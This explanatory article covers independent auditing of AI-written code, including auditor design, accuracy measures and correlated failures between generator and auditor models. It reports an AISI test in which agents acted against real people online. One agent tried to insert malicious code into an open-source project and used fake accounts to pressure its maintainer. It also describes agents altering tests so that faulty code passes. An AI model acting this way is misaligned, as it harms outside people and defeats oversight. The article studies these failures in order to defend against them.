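# Independent auditing of AI-written code: how auditing modules work and who audits them

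## Why AI-written code gets a separate auditor

An auditing module for AI-written code examines proposed code and either decides whether it may go into real use or advises the people who decide. It is separate from the AI model that wrote the code, though the same company may build both. The idea comes from code review, the long-standing practice in which one programmer reads another's changes before they join the shared program. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this practice worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run programs on their own, write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, so developers have begun to use machines to review code as well.

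### The terms, in one small example

Suppose a company asks an AI model for a function that tells whether a given year is a leap year, and the model returns this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year function returns "true" whenever the year is divisible by four. It passes the company's three tests, which expect false for 2023 and true for 2024 and 2000. But it is wrong about 2100, because the Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years that aren't divisible by 400, and none of the tests covers such a year. The function is wrong about three years in any 400 consecutive years, so ten test years picked at random would expose the fault only about 7% of the time.

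The *generator* is the model that wrote the function. The *specification* is the statement of what the code is supposed to do, here "true for leap years in the Gregorian calendar", or perhaps just "true for leap years", which leaves more room for the mistake. An *oracle* is whatever determines whether the code's behaviour is right, such as a test, a proof checker or a person. The three tests on file are an oracle for only three years. The *auditor* is the separate system that examines the function. The *deployment gate* is the step at which the company accepts the code, sends it back or blocks it before it runs in real use. The auditor's verdict may determine the outcome, or a person may read the verdict and decide.

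An auditor can miss faulty code or flag correct code, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. *Recall* is the share of faulty code that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of correct code that it flags. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, 50 are faulty. An auditor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 40 of the faulty changes and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so about 70% of its alarms are false. The 865 changes it approves still include 10 faulty ones, so approval lowers the chance that a change is faulty from 5% to about 1.2%.

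### Code for others and code for the agent itself

*Self-generated code* is code that an AI system writes. Most of it is for someone else to use, such as a payments page or the leap-year function, but the term also covers an agent's changes to its own tools, its prompts (the standing instructions it works from) or the program that runs it. In 2025 ISACA, the professional association of information-systems auditors, issued guidance on such self-modifying AI. One of the risks it named was "code drift", in which small deviations accumulate with each rewrite until nobody can recognise what the system originally did.

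Errors are more dangerous when an agent rewrites itself, because one bad change can affect every later change. A faulty leap-year function does damage wherever it runs, but only until someone corrects it. Suppose instead that an agent edits the program that runs its own tests, and the edit causes a crashed test to count as a passed one. Nothing looks broken, and the test results may even look better than before. Every later change, including any attempted repair, then goes through the damaged test program, which lets through faults it would once have stopped. An audit has its best chance of catching the problem before that first edit takes effect, while the evidence is still reliable.

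The two senses are harder to separate at an AI developer. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* points out that AI-written code there can become part of the systems that train, evaluate or improve later models. The model's code then helps determine what its successor will be like, even though the model is not editing itself.

### How much AI writes, and how much people read

Business Standard reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, merged (accepted into its production systems), up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers there were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude is thus already writing most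 of a program that it uses to edit files and run commands, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of that program.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing it afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. By October, chief executive Sundar Pichai was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, Hindustan Times reported in *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

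Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to a Russian-language news account, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), agents handled 11.9% of pull requests (packages of proposed changes) entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. A person still had to steer or contribute to the other 88% or so, and a person checks every change before release.

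Someone who steers an agent towards a solution is closer to a co-author than a checker, and may well share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, so the 88% does not measure review. The relevant safeguard is the separate check before release, and its thoroughness is harder to measure.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy systems. A follow-up with the same title (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own measurements, that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, double the share in March. However, their success rate was 25% for writing the software that serves a trained model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* drew on the same material to point out that work that looks finished can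 contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

These companies build coding models, so their habits may not be typical. *Why AI isn't writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), which draws on publisher LeadDev's own report on software releases, found that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* cites a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that found AI writes most of the code at most US technology companies. These findings are unlikely to both describe the whole industry.

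Most evidence on unreviewed code comes from firms with a commercial interest in the problem. Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and found that merges with no review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani, who cites the figure, warns that Faros sells into this market. The figure is also a relative increase, so a rise from 3% to 4% of merges would look about the same as a rise from 30% to 40%. In New Relic's study, most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, and the leaders surveyed favoured more monitoring, which New Relic sells. Neither result shows how much code goes unread, but the Faros figure is based on tracked activity rather than survey answers.

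### The case for a separate module

The most practical argument for a separate auditor is the volume of code. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the bottleneck at a Google Cloud team moving from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also reports that AI speeds up code production and that review is the next bottleneck. Osmani cites Faros figures showing that the median length of a review rose 441.5% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. A team in that position can slow down, merge code unread or automate some of the reading. Anthropic chose automation, and its Code Review tool raised the share of internal pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%, according to company figures cited by Osmani.

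Even if the volume of code were no problem, a separate auditor would be useful because a generator can miss its own errors. A generator that works from the rule "every fourth year" will write a leap-year function by that rule and is likely to write the tests the same way, so the tests won't reveal the mistake. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because an agent may alter what a program does and then "fix" the test to match. A separate auditor might understand the rule differently, but it is unclear how likely this is when the auditor is another AI model, since two models can have the same blind spots.

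Financial auditors have long relied on separation of duties, under which the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it. The rule applies even to honest and competent employees, because it means a bad payment goes through only if two people fail or collude, instead of after a single lapse. For AI-written code, it means that the generator cannot approve its own code for deployment, however confident its account of that code.

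### The case against

A separate auditor uses computing time and delays changes. InfoQ reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Osmani argues that a heavy review pipeline adds friction and no benefit for a two-person prototype with no users. He would set the depth of review by the damage a failure could do. That seems right, and it suggests that a separate auditor is justified for some code but not all.

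False alarms do subtler harm. In the invented example, seven alarms in ten were false. Engineers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss alarms without checking them, including the three real ones. An auditor with high recall can therefore stop few faults in practice. Real tools differ a good deal in how often they raise false alarms, so this objection is stronger against some than others.

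Code from better generators may still need a separate auditor, because the number of faults depends on the volume of code as well as the fault rate. If the fault rate per change falls by a third while the number of changes rises by half, the number of faults stays the same, and at Anthropic the volume of merged code has risen eightfold. Some people think better generators will make separate auditing unnecessary. The best evidence for this comes from Pichai, who said that code rollbacks at Google, in which developers restore an earlier version after a bug or other problem, have fallen by a third, Hindustan Times reports. But he was speaking about his own company's tools, and rollbacks count only the faults that somebody noticed.

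Others would put the effort into tests. O'Reilly's *The New Software Lifecycle* says that tests become the main way to tell an agent what "correct" means, and that agents do the first 80% of a feature quickly but still struggle with edge cases and the connections between systems. The year 2100 is an edge case. A richer set of tests would have caught the error if someone had thought of century years, and part of an auditor's job is to notice when nobody has. The auditor may miss this too. Osmani observes that models review the code in front of them and rarely flag a requirement that nobody wrote down. He also describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen improves the specification by writing detailed plans before his agents start, but he also built an automated gate that checks the code before it merges.

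New Relic's study supports another option, monitoring the code once it runs. Help Net Security explains that AI-generated code often reads well but fails on edge cases, simultaneous operations or complicated changes of state, which a reviewer scanning the source is unlikely to spot. This is a fair criticism of any audit that only involves reading the code. But monitoring finds faults after deployment, which is tolerable for a slow web page and much less so for a leaked database or an agent that has damaged its own test program.

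### Malice as well as mistakes

All of these arguments treat faulty code as an accident, but an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, showed in July 2026 that an auditor may have to deal with worse than accidents. The institute had run one cyber security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to its statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

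The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The institute reported in its October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that the model had also made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes get in. The maintainer refused the pull request, and the institute found no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). The test ran with internet access on and misuse filters off, conditions the institute said do not reflect commercial use of the model.

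A generator's past mistakes are some guide to where its next accidental one will be. But a generator that plants a flaw can choose a spot that reviewers tend to skip, supply an innocent explanation and, as in this case, try to sway the reviewer. The review gate worked in July because a person the model did not control made the final decision. The incident does not show what a second copy of Mythos 5 would have done as the reviewer.

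Ordinary mistakes raise the same difficulty. The auditor in the invented example cut the risk of an approved change being faulty from 5% to 1.2% by catching 80% of the faults. If it caught 80% of faults in general but only 40% of the kinds this generator tends to make, 30 of the 50 faulty changes would get through, and about 3.4% of approved changes would be faulty. Developers who built both systems might not know about the difference, so it is unclear how much their auditor's approval would prove.

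## How an auditing module reaches a verdict, and what it catches

CrossAudit is an auditing system meant for research projects where AI agents write code and run experiments. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes its design. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), also by the system's developer, then reports a long set of measurements, some of them unflattering, from tests on ordinary Python functions and on scientific code, results and data.

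### One change, from commit to receipt

Suppose the generator that wrote the leap-year function works under CrossAudit. It commits the function to a Git repository, which keeps every version of a project's files and gives each version its own identifier. The verdict will apply only to the version with that identifier, so nobody can get one version approved and deploy another. The rules and audit reports are in a second repository. The generator can't write to that repository, and the auditor can't write to the one that holds the code.

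Scripts check the function before any model reads it. The default set checks that structured files are readable and that every local file they list as an input exists. A stricter set for scientific work also requires a unit for every quantity and a source for every number in a report. Dong and Chen put the scripts first because models from different companies are trained on much the same public text and may share errors, while scripts aren't trained at all. But none of these scripts checks calendar rules, so the leap-year function passes.

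Next, an auditor model reads the committed files. It must come from a different vendor than the generator, and the audit won't run if the project's settings name the same vendor for both. This rule is meant to stop a model from judging its own output, because models tend to rate their own writing too highly. Dong and Chen concede that later studies found a smaller effect. The project declares the vendors itself, so the rule wouldn't catch a false declaration. The auditor sees the code and the task but not the generator's prompts or reasoning, so that the generator's explanations don't sway it.

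The auditor grades each finding as a blocker or an advisory. For example, "Returns true for 2100" should be a blocker, while a complaint about a variable name should be an advisory. Dong and Chen allow only two grades because they expect that more would lead to repeated exchanges between the two models about severity. The auditor's report must also cite the written rules it applied. A report that cites no rules can't pass the change and goes to a person.

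Ordinary code, not the auditor model, computes the verdict from the findings in a fixed order, starting with the script checks. If a script check failed, the system blocks the change, and no model can waive the failure. If the scripts passed but the model reported a blocker, the system either blocks the change or refers it to a person, depending on the project's settings.

A blocked change goes back to the generator, which has three rounds by default to fix it before the decision goes to a person. Rounds are limited because two models could otherwise keep correcting each other indefinitely, with every round looking reasonable. The easiest way to satisfy an auditor is sometimes to delete the failing test, so a "repair guard" inspects each revision. It rejects edits outside the files under audit and alerts the auditor to deleted assertions, skipped tests and new catch-all handlers, which hide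 errors without fixing them.

A change that passes gets a receipt recording the commit, the version of the rules and a digest of the findings. The digest is a short string computed from the findings, and it changes if anyone alters them. An outsider with the records can recompute it without trusting the company that ran the audit. Under Dong and Chen's protocol, a change without a valid receipt doesn't go forward. The receipt ties the verdict to the recorded findings, but it isn't evidence that the auditor understood the code, since it can be valid even if the auditor never considered the year 2100.

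### An audit that runs the program

CrossAudit's auditor model only reads, but Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) let their auditor use tools as well in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*. Claude Code first wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities from the manuals, without access to the existing source code. An auditing agent then started in a clean context, without the conversation that produced the code. It read the source, built the program, ran it on chosen inputs and compared the results with the manual and a checklist of features.

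The agent could accept the program, return it for repair, or refer an ambiguity to the human operator. After acceptance, another fresh agent searched for security defects with debuggers and memory checkers. Its findings went back to the generator, and the cycle repeated until no serious findings remained or the program had been through 20 security audits. The main agents on both sides ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so only their contexts were separate.

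The security audits did well. In the shell *dash*, for example, an agent noticed that recovering from a syntax error could skip the code that resets the parser. It built an input that took this path and caused an infinite loop, which the generator then fixed.

The audits against the manual were less reliable. In *less*, a program for paging through text, eleven options did nothing, and this went undetected through four audit rounds and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. *Make*, which builds other software from its source code, passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audit rounds, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. Auditors also reported faults that didn't exist. One wrongly objected to how *grep* handled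 a negative limit, the generator changed it, and the next auditor had the change reversed.

Shafique and colleagues finally fuzzed the programs, feeding them large amounts of random or mutated input to try to make them crash or hang. They had barred the auditors from fuzzing so that this test would be independent of the audits. Fuzzing found 5 distinct failures in the AI-written utilities and 19 in the established versions. That is a good result for the whole process, but fuzzing can't detect an option that does nothing. The study also had no unaudited set of programs for comparison, so how much the audits contributed is unknown.

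### Reviewers that AI companies use

Anthropic's Code Review sends several agents through a pull request in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves. The tool then posts ranked comments but neither approves nor blocks the change. Teams can adjust what it flags with a rules file in the same repository as the code, whereas CrossAudit keeps its rules where the generator can't write to them.

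Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's tool finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, and an average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. The true share of incorrect findings may be higher, because some engineers may ignore bad findings instead of marking them. The 1% figure also doesn't count bugs the tool missed.

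Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the closest thing to a recall figure. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Catching a third would be useful, since all of these bugs had got past the existing safeguards. But Anthropic gives no false-positive rate. It also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the estimate is little evidence of how well Claude reviews code written by Claude.

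At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, with different instructions for each task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, and its developers warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

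In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an automated system that puts some changes into Meta's codebase with no human review. RADAR first checks where a change came from. For a change made by an AI tool, the tool's standing instructions for that kind of change must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident. Instructions with "test" in their name don't qualify, so that people keep control of the testing machinery. A statistical model then scores the risk, and a language model has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code,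 with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR runs automatic checks last.

By Meta's count, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. However, RADAR selects changes because they look safe, and removing unused code would seldom cause an incident even if nobody reviewed it. The figures suggest that Meta is good at picking out low-risk changes, but they don't show that its reviewer finds faults better than a person does.

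### The price of catching more

Any auditor can catch more faults by objecting more often, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate that came with it. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall at OpenAI because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They put the choice as a sum. If *p* is the chance that a finding is right, *S* the cost it saves when right, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage done by a false alarm, the expected benefit of reporting it is

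*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose a finding takes 10 minutes to check, a false alarm does damage worth another 20 minutes, and a correct finding saves an hour. The reviewer should then report the finding only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. If a correct finding would save 100 hours, a probability of 0.5% is enough.

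A single setting for everybody will therefore be wrong for some users. OpenAI itself uses different settings. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the automated checks that grade code during a model's training can be oversensitive, because no developer has to deal with the false alarms.

### What CrossAudit caught

Dong measured both rates. He used short Python problems from two public collections. Each problem had some tests that the generator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could see and a larger set that it couldn't. The generator attempted 540 problems twice, producing 1,080 programs. Dong discarded the 60 that failed the visible tests. Of the rest, 110 failed the hidden tests, and these are the "defective" programs. The other 910 passed everything, and he drew 150 of them at random as the "correct" set. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, saw each problem's description, the visible tests and the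 program.

This is a harder sample than AI-written code in general, because the visible tests had already removed the most obvious failures. Those tests caught 60 of the 170 faulty programs. If the auditor catches 30% of the remaining 110, the two together catch 93 of 170, or 55%. But these programs are self-contained functions with a typical reference solution of six lines, so the results may not carry over to changes in a large program.

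A single reading by the auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Dong had it read each program eight times and counted a program as caught if any reading reported a blocker. That raised recall to 30.0% (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 40.7%), and the auditor flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Recall was still rising at the eighth reading, which added 1.9 percentage points on average. This is 17/(8 × 110), because 17 of the 110 defective programs were flagged in only one reading, and that reading had a one-in-eight chance of being the last.

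| Auditor and rule for counting a flag | Readings | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blockers only | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blockers only | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding | 8 | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with one added rule, blockers only | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, blockers only | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three models pooled, blockers only | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
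| Claude Sonnet 4.6, blockers only | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

At these rates, an approval adds little evidence that a program is correct. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 10.8% were defective. If the eight-reading rates held for all of them, the auditor would flag 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones, and 9.2% of the programs it approved would still be defective.

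The added rule in the table, which told the auditor to "find what the visible tests do not cover", doubled recall and more than doubled the false positives. In a separate experiment, Dong let the generator revise its code once after the audit. The rule raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, but the confidence interval includes zero, so it isn't clear that the rule improved the code.

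The auditor can also flag a defective program for the wrong reason. Dong kept the full text of one reading, in which the auditor made findings on nine defective programs and described the actual failure in five to seven of them. Some false positives may be real defects, since a program counts as correct here if it passed the hidden tests. In a repeat run the auditor flagged 20 such programs, and two of them differed from the reference solution on an input that the hidden tests had left out.

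### Faults that the specification never settled

Three models read the 110 defective programs 20 times in total and never flagged 57 of them. Dong had two AI raters examine these misses, and they agreed that in 44 (77%) the problem description didn't specify what the hidden tests required.

The leap-year function shows how this can happen. Suppose the specification is only "true for leap years" and a hidden test requires false for 1900. That is correct in the Gregorian calendar, but 1900 was a leap year in the Julian calendar, which Russia still used at the time. An auditor that accepts "true" for 1900 has missed a fault by the test's standard, even though the specification doesn't rule out that answer.

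The 77% needs some caution because the rating was made after the misses were known. An earlier classification of the same programs had attributed most of the misses to inputs that the visible tests never tried, and the result reversed when Dong changed the question and the raters. Both raters were AI systems. One was the agent that ran the study, and the other was GPT-6 Astra, one of the three auditors whose misses were under examination. The rating has some outside support, since other researchers had separately listed 12 of the problems as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those had produced defective programs, and Dong's raters called nine of them unsettled.

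Dong also had a model repair the specifications of 32 missed programs by adding a missing rule to each description, and the auditor then read the code again. It correctly diagnosed nine faults, compared with none with the original description and none with filler text of the same length. In the other 23 cases, the new rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five problems, too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the idea that the auditor misses some faults because the specification is incomplete.

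If the idea is right, a better auditor model would fix only part of the problem, because the rest requires someone to say what the code should do. Shafique and colleagues had their agents ask a person about ambiguities before writing any code, but many ambiguities surfaced only as the agents wrote it.

### Errors that agree with each other

Scripts and models caught different faults in Dong's tests on scientific work. For the test on results, he built 74 small research reports, each containing a fault. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the program's log disagreed somewhere. The other 25 were "fabrications", in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. CrossAudit's script traces each number in a report to its source and compares the two. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the fabrications, because every number in the fabrications matched its source.

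The auditor model flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, 21 of them with a sound explanation. It usually did so by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be clean, but Dong found that eight of those findings pointed to real mistakes in how he had built the reports. Rerunning the program and comparing the output caught 70 of the 74 faults.

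In the test on data, a script written from each table's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables and flagged no clean ones. The model caught 65 and flagged four of 140 clean tables. Together they caught 112, because the model caught errors that no script checked for, such as an average atomic radius far too small given the spread of the values. But the model caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a script finds easily.

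In the test on scientific code, the auditor's verdicts depended heavily on how the task was worded. Given a whole research problem and a program for one step of it, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that the program didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong reworded the task to focus on the single step, those rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0% for the same programs.

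A consistent error also occurred in Dong's own research. An AI agent, Claude, designed and ran the studies under his direction, and in one study it had the auditor examine the wrong programs for 384 readings. Every automatic check passed because the checks confirmed only that all conditions used the same program, not that it was the right one. Claude eventually noticed the error while reading through a rating sheet.

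### Why the same-vendor comparison doesn't settle independence

Dong also replaced the OpenAI auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the generator's own vendor. Over eight readings, it caught 4 of the 110 defective programs instead of 33, a drop of 26.4 percentage points. Dong rightly does not treat this as strong evidence that a model is more lenient toward code from related models, even though the drop is large.

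When only blockers counted, Sonnet flagged defective programs less often than the OpenAI model, and also flagged fewer of the correct ones (3.3% against 16.0%). When Dong counted findings of any severity, Sonnet caught more of the defective programs (59.1% against 34.5%) but also flagged more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). Sonnet had evidently reported findings on many of these programs but graded them as minor.

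The two models also didn't benefit equally from repeated readings. CrossAudit ran Sonnet at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so eight readings caught little more than one would have. The OpenAI model's answers varied, so each new reading could catch something the earlier ones had missed. The gap after a single reading was 10.1 points.

Even with those differences removed, the experiment would lack a comparison, because all the programs came from one Claude model. If Sonnet also missed most faults in code written by an OpenAI model or a person, its poor results here would reflect a general tendency not to block. There would be reason to suspect a shared weakness only if Sonnet did clearly worse on Claude's faults than on comparable faults from elsewhere.

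OpenAI has published a comparison closer to that one. Trębacz and colleagues tested one reviewer on known bugs in both Codex-written and human-written code, and it found a consistently larger share of the bugs in the human-written code. The test used only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it excluded bugs that both reviewers would miss. The developers suggest that the Codex-written code may have been harder to check, but the same gap would appear if the reviewer shared Codex's blind spots.

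## Measuring whether author and auditor fail together

OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code. A gap like this makes it unreliable to estimate how many faulty programs will ship by multiplying the generator's fault rate by the auditor's miss rate. Suppose a generator puts a fault in 10% of its programs and an auditor misses 10% of faults. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 1% of programs will ship with a fault. This estimate holds only if the two systems fail independently, so that the auditor catches this generator's faults as often as any others.

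### The escape formula

How far the multiplication goes wrong depends on how the two failure rates vary from task to task. For a given task, let *b* be the chance that the generator makes a fault, and *t* the chance that the auditor misses the fault if there is one. The chance that a fault escapes on that task is *b* × *t*, as long as nothing except the task itself links the two failures. Over all tasks, the escape probability is the average of that product, E[*b*·*t*], where E stands for an average over the tasks the system meets in real use. Covariance means the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

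E[*b*·*t*] = E[*b*]·E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the simple product of the two failure rates, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the auditor tends to be weak on the same tasks as the generator, and negative if the auditor tends to be strong where the generator is weak.

Here is an invented example with two sorts of task:

| | Share of tasks | *b* | *t* | *b*·*t* |
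|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 90% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Average over all tasks | | 0.068 | 0.170 | 0.042 |

Multiplying the averages, 0.068 × 0.17, predicts that a fault will ship in 1.2% of tasks, but the actual rate is 4.2%. Nearly all of the shipped faults come from the hard tasks, where the generator is most likely to introduce a fault and the auditor is most likely to miss it.

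Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published this kind of analysis in 1985, for programs that separate teams write from the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI models that write, defend and test software. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same pool of programmers, so each input is as hard for one team as for the other. The covariance then equals the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. When it is positive, even teams that work separately will fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

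Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately diverse programs can fail together less often than independent ones would. Inputs that are hard for a program built by one method may be easy for a program built by another, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose the auditor in the example missed only 5% of faults on the hard tasks but about 18% on the ordinary ones. Its average miss rate would still be about 17%, but a fault would ship in only 0.6% of tasks, half the rate expected under independence.

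Ghanem turns the formula into a measurement, the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = escape rate ÷ (generator's fault rate × auditor's miss rate on independently planted faults).

The escape rate is the generator's fault rate times the auditor's miss rate on those faults, so ρ also equals the auditor's miss rate on the generator's faults divided by its miss rate on planted faults. In the table, the auditor misses 61% of the generator's faults and would miss 17% of faults planted evenly across the tasks, so ρ is about 3.6. For the complementary auditor, ρ is about 0.5.

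A high ρ can arise because some tasks are hard for both systems, even if they share no blind spot. In the example, the generator and the auditor need not have any training in common. The auditor would also miss 61% of the faults made by a human programmer who struggled with the same tasks. And if the tester had planted the same proportion of faults on the hard tasks as the generator made there, ρ would have been 1. OpenAI's comparison has the same ambiguity. The remedy depends on the explanation, because another auditor may lack the blind spot but will probably find the hard tasks hard too.

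### Programs written apart that fail together

The best evidence on whether programs fail together comes from *N-version programming*. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. This would make software extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe that experiment and repeat it with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

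In the original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote, without communicating, a program that reads radar points and decides whether to authorise a missile launch. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same research group later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

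Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model was asked for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests, the entry requirement Knight and Leveson had set. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program. Twenty-seven never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

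One geometric mistake accounts for most of this. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program would therefore report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, when they do.

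The Rust programs failed only on those two launch conditions. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 inputs on which programs failed together, when about 5 would be expected if their failures were independent. The 429 joint failures therefore rule out independence for these programs, but they mostly reflect one shared mistake repeated across many inputs. They are weak evidence about how often agents would share a mistake on other specifications.

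Switching to another agent reduced shared failures only slightly. Among programs that failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). However, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

The researchers then formed every possible trio of programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the first average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three members share. The average of 131 is about what would result if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, because a random trio would include at least two of those 18 programs 31% of the time. This also fits the fact that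 no trio in the study failed more than 419 times. If so, voting removed nearly every failure except those on the shared inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader set of 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and the researchers kept those that passed three basic tests. In about two thirds of pairs, the solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

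They also measured how much voting helps compared with what it would achieve if the solutions failed independently. A single solution passed every test 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. That is 44% of the gain expected from independent failures, which implies that five independent programs would have reached roughly 95%. The share was 43% for votes among three. When all the solutions came from the same model, the share fell to 27% for three and 24% for five. Changing the style of prompt made almost no difference.

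The choice of partner mattered a good deal. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain in votes among five. But no combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which was fully correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the best pairing that included it. Adding a version from a weaker model can therefore make the result slightly worse, even if it makes failures more independent.

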